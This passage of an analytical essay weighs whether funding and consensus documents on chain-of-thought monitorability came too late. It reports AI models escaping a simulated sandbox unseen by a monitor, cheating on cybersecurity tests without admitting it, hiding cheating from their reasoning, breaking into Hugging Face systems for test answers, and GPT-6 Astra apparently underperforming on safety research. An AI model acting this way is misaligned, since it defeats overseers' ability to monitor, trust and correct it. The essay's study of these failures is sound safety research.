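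There is less evidence that consensus documents gave governments something to act on. Officials from Japan, South Korea, France, Singapore and the EU's AI Office contributed to the first Singapore Consensus, so it could reach governments that employ few specialists of their own. It is unknown whether any of them funded research on chains of thought because of it. The UK moved fastest, but its institute had six of the position paper's authors on staff and did not need an international document to learn about the subject.

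Policy analysts also took up monitorability before the second Singapore Consensus made it a priority. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites a report on policy options for preserving monitorability that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published on 24 September 2025, 71 days after the position paper and about ten months before the consensus.

### What would settle the question

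Funders already hold much of the missing evidence. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, leaving 41 shortlisted teams without a grant. The more of those teams dropped their projects, the more the grants influenced what researchers studied. The fairest comparison would be between proposals just above and just below the cut-off, since the strongest teams are more likely to succeed with or without a grant, but this would require the reviewers' scores.

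Open Philanthropy could look at how proposals changed. It told some applicants to revise and resubmit their expressions of interest, so its files should contain earlier and later versions of the same idea. A team that first proposed to study whether models admit to using hints, then switched to encoded reasoning after staff replied, would be a clear case of steering. Applicants could also say what they would have worked on otherwise, although new grantees may be inclined to flatter the funder. Their answers could be checked against what they published before the call.

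The useful records for judging the consensus documents' influence are those of their intended readers. A programme officer's notes might show that a line in the Singapore Consensus led the officer to add chains of thought to a list of topics, or that the officer had already heard about the subject from a colleague at a laboratory. The companies could say when their main studies began and what prompted them. Publication dates cannot show either, because a paper published after a call may have been under way for months before it.

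## What the delay cost

Even if funders' records showed that grants change what researchers study, a delay of a few months would have done little harm unless the field lost something in that time that earlier work could have saved. In the worst case, developers made their models harder to monitor through training choices that better guidance would have prevented. But monitorability may have declined for reasons that no research could have changed. The delay may also have left the field without good measurements of the first reasoning models, or used up time when chains of thought were unusually easy to read. Most of the evidence on these possibilities dates from the second half of 2026.

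### Little sign of decline by the end of 2025

On 18 December 2025, OpenAI published *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 task environments. They work in three ways:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's surroundings, such as by planting the comment "must ship today", and ask whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed.
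- Process evaluations use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires particular theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations ask whether a monitor can predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the agent cheated on its tests.

The score multiplies two rates:

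g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models fairly monitorable, especially when they reasoned for longer. Scores were very low, however, on one test of whether models reveal that they are trying to agree with the user. In two of OpenAI's own large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which tracked the same score over training in two models, likewise reports that monitorability can improve without anyone aiming for it.

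This was good news about the first danger in the position paper, that more reinforcement learning would make reasoning less readable. OpenAI cautioned that it had data from only two runs and that much larger ones might behave differently. Still, the best measurements available in December 2025 showed no general decline. If funders and consensus writers had been slow over the previous fifteen months, the delay had not yet reduced monitorability in any way that these tests could detect.

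OpenAI found an early sign that larger models may be harder to monitor than smaller ones of equal capability. It trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of a hundred and gave them all the same reinforcement learning tasks. A small model that reasoned at length could often match the capability of a large one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. But the small model needed more computing power to produce an answer, and OpenAI called this extra computing power a "monitorability tax". The company trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

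### What changed during 2026

In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and three universities published a study of whether models can control what their reasoning shows. They gave models ordinary problems with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to avoid the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. A model that can follow such instructions might also be able to keep evidence of misbehaviour out of its reasoning.

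According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most models followed instructions about their reasoning less than 10% of the time, although they followed instructions about their final answer between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR" in its reasoning, noted that it had already written the word and then wrote it four more times. The Decoder gives the highest score for controlling reasoning as 36.1%, while Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives it as about 15.4%. OpenAI called the low scores good news for monitoring. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but further training after pretraining and longer reasoning both reduced it.

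That reassurance lasted about six months. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, followed the instructions 60.9% of the time in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The rate was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

Being able to control a chain of thought is different from using that ability to hide something. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and six of OpenAI's monitorability evaluations, and found that the relationship depended on the kind of control and the evaluation used. So the jump to 60.9% does not directly measure lost monitorability. But OpenAI reported that Astra's monitorability had decreased substantially and, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, said that the set of tasks Astra could complete without a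 chain of thought had "greatly expanded".

Evidence from outside the companies supports this. On 2 December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. One AISI test finds the hardest maths problems a model can solve without writing out its working, and measures their difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. The best result before Astra was about 6 minutes. Astra reached about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

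AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

In another AISI test, recent models escaped a weak simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor more often than earlier models did. The monitor had access only to the models' actions, so the result does not show that chain-of-thought monitoring had failed. If anything, it makes readable reasoning more valuable, because monitoring actions alone, the obvious substitute, is also becoming less effective.

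In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight might erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties they tracked had weakened faster than they had anticipated.

The clear decline therefore came in 2026, about two years after o1 and one year after the position paper. Researchers had more time than many people had feared in 2025, but any project still running in the autumn of 2026 was studying a property that had already weakened in some of the newest models.

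### If the decline follows pretraining

Whether earlier research could have prevented any of this depends on the cause. In November 2026, Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out which stages of a model's development affect monitorability most. Their paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, uses two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the one it writes.

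The researchers found that models' ability to reason without writing anything down was closely correlated with progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Perplexity measures this progress and is lower when the model predicts better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

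This makes it harder to preserve monitorability through careful training. A developer can choose not to grade the chain of thought, but the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. The argument from necessity still holds, but a better network may do more in each unwritten step, or recall a result that a weaker one would have to work out. Companies would not have made their models worse at predicting text because of an earlier funding call.

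Earlier research could have given developers a reliable estimate of how quickly unwritten reasoning was improving, so they could plan for a date after which they would need an alternative to chain-of-thought monitoring. They could also have started developing that alternative sooner. After finding that Astra was harder to monitor, OpenAI said it was investigating alternatives such as monitoring the model's activations. A team that began such work in early 2025 would have had about eighteen months before Astra appeared.

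Even if better pretraining always makes a model harder to monitor, a company can still accept a monitorability tax and use a smaller model that reasons for longer, at least for its riskiest work. For a company handling millions of requests, longer reasoning can mean higher costs and slower answers, according to the Russian business publication Инк. Companies could therefore have avoided some of the decline in monitorability by accepting these drawbacks. Earlier research might have measured the drawbacks sooner, but each company would still have had to choose to accept them.

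OpenAI found other causes that developers control more directly. Some architectural changes also improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. The study published in March, however, had found that reinforcement learning greatly reduced such control. Both results may be right for the models and training methods each study used, but a funder or committee that had based its advice on the March study would have had to revise it within eight months.

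### When a company knows the advice and proceeds

Earlier guidance seems most likely to have mattered for architecture, since a company can choose it. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI changed its models so they can think for longer before producing each token of the chain of thought. This seems to make them more capable and may make their written reasoning sparser. OpenAI disputed a press report that a new technique might have made Astra's reasoning less transparent. According to Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat*, the company acknowledged that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but said it had not intended this.

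OpenAI had advice available from its own staff. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the position paper. The paper had asked developers to consider monitorability in exactly this kind of decision. Its first authors, Korbak and Balesni, had also joined OpenAI, and Understanding AI reports that they seem to have raised concerns there about keeping AI systems legible. OpenAI dismissed both around the start of October 2026. It says they mishandled sensitive information, and they dispute its account.

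The same advice from a funder or an international committee six months earlier probably would not have influenced OpenAI more than a paper by its own chief scientist. OpenAI also did much of what the paper recommended. It measured monitorability and published the unwelcome result. It also released the model, which the recommendations allowed.

Guidance that set an agreed threshold might have worked, because it could have given each company some assurance that its competitors would keep their models' reasoning readable too. But the second Singapore Consensus did not propose a threshold even in July 2026, so publishing the same text a year earlier would not have helped. In this case the documents' modest content was probably a bigger problem than their timing.

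### Chains of thought that reached the grader by accident

The clearest avoidable damage would come from rewarding models based on their chain of thought, which researchers had warned about since at least March 2025. Two companies have disclosed doing this by accident.

OpenAI built a system to detect training runs that graded chains of thought, applied it to past runs, and found some that had done so. It then investigated whether the affected models had become harder to monitor and concluded that any effect was unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's arguments for that conclusion.

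The same review reports that Anthropic exposed the chains of thought of Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as at least the second independent incident at the company. It argues that such failures could be very dangerous with more powerful systems, especially once AI does much of the development work and people have less time to check it.

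The 8% exposure could have changed more or less than 8% of the model's reasoning, depending on what the graders checked. A grader that checks only whether a program runs would give the same reward whether or not it saw the reasoning, but one that penalises suspicious plans might teach the model to leave them out of its reasoning, even if it saw only a small share of episodes. To measure the effect, Anthropic would need to train a second version of Mythos in the same way but without the exposure, which would be very expensive.

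These accidents weaken the case that guidance came too late. The companies' researchers already knew that grading the reasoning was risky, and the errors occurred in carrying out the training, so restating the principle would have done little. Software that searched for violations helped OpenAI, and an outside team could hardly have built it without access to the company's training systems. But an international document could have advised developers to run such checks and publish the results. If the first Singapore Consensus had done so in May 2025, a company might have caught such an error before it affected another generation of models.

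Hiding the reasoning from the grader would not have been enough, either. In the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its output that it had cheated in a certain way to complete a task. The model then stopped mentioning the cheating in its chain of thought as well, although nobody had penalised the reasoning. This is the indirect pressure that the position paper described. The coding agent could learn the same habit if its developer penalised closing messages that admitted to special-casing a date.

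*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* identifies another way monitorability declines, in which a reward that fails to capture what the developer wants makes the reasoning less informative. Its experiments demonstrated the damage and began to reduce it. Research of this kind best supports the view that the delay did harm. It concerns decisions that developers make all the time, outsiders can do it with modest resources, and it produces advice more specific than a warning not to grade the chain of thought. If it had started earlier, some of that advice might have been ready before companies trained their 2026 models. No one knows how much monitorability it would have saved, because no one has measured how much pretraining, architecture and rewards each contributed to the decline in any frontier model.

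### What nobody measured at the time

Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI had its first convincing results from reasoning models in mid-2023, more than a year before it released o1. Only OpenAI's staff could have measured monitorability then. Outsiders could study R1's reasoning from January 2025, but they had no broad, shared set of tests until 23 April 2026, 588 days after o1's release. On that date, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of OpenAI's datasets and the code for its score.

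Researchers can fill some of this gap. A model's weights do not change with age, so anyone can still run the new tests on R1, and OpenAI included o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini in parts of its 2025 work. But outsiders cannot test a closed model that its developer has withdrawn. Intermediate versions of a model would best show when monitorability began to change, but outsiders cannot recover them if the developer did not keep them.

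The gap makes some recent results hard to interpret. In July 2026, AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that they often did not reason about the cheating in their chains of thought, and that some wrote hardly any reasoning for the step AISI had flagged. Running the same tests on o1 in 2024 would have shown whether monitorability has declined since then or whether reasoning models have always behaved this way when cheating takes little thought.

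Even the measurements that companies publish can be difficult to compare. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking put the model's control over its reasoning at 0.3% for chains of 10,000 characters. Astra's 60.9% was for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, which are probably less than half as long. Control falls as chains get longer, so comparing these two figures would exaggerate the change. It is fairer to compare Astra's figure with GPT-5.5 Thinking's 1.7%, which was measured over the same range of lengths.

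Reporting has improved quickly, however. The table shows when some of the main system cards and technical reports appeared and what they cover.

| Model | Date of report | What the developer reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 Mar 2026 | How much reading the chain of thought helps a monitor, and how far the model can control it |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | Monitors with and without access to the reasoning; Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over it than Mythos Preview |
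| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | A substantial decrease in monitorability, with tests both with and without attempts at evasion |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Oct 2026 | Legibility, and monitors that saw actions, reasoning or both; monitoring was "more challenging" than for past models |
| Beam | Nov 2026 | Scores on OpenAI's public evaluations, compared with those of GLM-5.3-Flash |

The monitorability chapter in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is nearly 30 pages long and includes an external evaluation by AISI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers monitorability much more briefly, but it shows the benefit of a public test. Beam's developers used one fixed monitor for both models, so a difference in scores would be more likely to reflect the models than the test.

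In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Jacob Davies and Theo Bearman checked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind against five indicators. All three companies fully disclosed how much reading the reasoning helps a monitor. They only partly disclosed the other four: legibility, faithfulness, how often monitors catch harmful behaviour, and outside access to the reasoning and architecture. The companies also defined and tested these differently.

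OpenAI was the first to include this kind of measurement in a standard release, with GPT-5.4 Thinking. That was less than eight months after the position paper and about four months before the second Singapore Consensus ranked the topic, so the leading companies did not need the Consensus to start reporting. An earlier edition of the Consensus with a standard test might have made their reports easier to compare, and would have mattered more to developers who had nobody working on monitorability.

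### An estimate of the research months lost

The cost in research time is easier to estimate, at least roughly. Take the five projects in Schmidt Sciences' programme whose titles are squarely about chains of thought, and suppose that the funder had moved as fast as it reasonably could. The estimate rests on four assumptions:

- Schmidt Sciences could have opened its call 60 days after o1 instead of 182, so that every project would have started four months earlier.
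- The projects started in mid-August 2025, the middle of the planned quarter, and last 15 months, halfway between the planned minimum and maximum.
- Work on this subject was most useful until 3 September 2026, when OpenAI published Astra's system card.
- Half of the work would have happened without the grants.

On these assumptions, each project had 12.6 months before Astra and has 2.4 months after it. Starting in mid-April 2025, it would have fitted all 15 months in beforehand. The loss is therefore:

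5 projects × 2.4 months × ½ = 6 project-months

The estimated loss depends on how long the projects lasted. It is zero if they lasted only 12 months, because they finished before Astra anyway, and 10 project-months if they lasted 18. Counting other funders' grants would increase the total.

The cut-off date is the most doubtful assumption. Research on chains of thought still had some use after September 2026, and the models most academics study are as readable as before. The estimate also gives every month equal value, but projects that started four months earlier would have finished in mid-July 2026, seven weeks before Astra's release and almost certainly too late to affect its design.

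If Schmidt Sciences had held its call until the second Singapore Consensus ranked the topic, none of the projects would have started before Astra appeared. By the same method, the loss would have been 5 × 12.6 × ½, or about 32 project-months. By opening its call in March 2025, Schmidt Sciences avoided this loss, which is about five times as large as the one its own delay caused.

Some losses came from not using existing methods and had little to do with research. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. OpenAI later said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught this if it had been running. OpenAI had good evidence that the monitor worked but was not using it there. It now monitors its frontier models in most settings and evaluates their monitorability during training, according to its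 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Later research may also be harder to do. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes an OpenAI report that Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% in similar tasks presented as capabilities research. In most of the sessions that first drew attention to the problem, Astra's chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence of a deliberate strategy. Still, researchers who rely on such models may get less help than their predecessors did, and may not be able to tell from the models' chain of thought.

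### What earlier money might have displaced

Moving sooner would have left less money for other research. The five projects might have cost $2.5 million, which would pay for two to eight projects on reading a model's activations at the rates Schmidt Sciences offered for interpretability in 2026. If better pretraining is the main cause of the decline, the activation projects might have been more useful by late 2026, when developers needed alternatives to reading the chain of thought.

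Money spent in late 2024 would also have gone to less certain questions. Baker and co-authors had not yet published, R1 was not available, and the usual test was whether a model mentioned a hint. Some of that work would have become outdated. The reversal over reinforcement learning and control shows how quickly results can change even with better methods and newer models.

More access to the reasoning is not always better. In the British test, GPT-6.2 Astra missed more violations when it had more access to the reasoning of the closely related GPT-6 Astra. According to Exame, AISI warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI did not explain the result or say how many cases it covered, so it is weak evidence about monitoring in general. But a funder that had treated readable reasoning as valuable in itself might have spent heavily on preserving it and too little on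 finding out when it misleads.

The choice between chains of thought and other safeguards is less stark than these budgets suggest. OpenAI notes that researchers can also use its monitorability evaluations to test monitors that read a model's activations. Good tests built in 2025 would still be useful after chains of thought had become less informative, because developers would need to check whether a replacement catches as much as chain-of-thought monitoring did.
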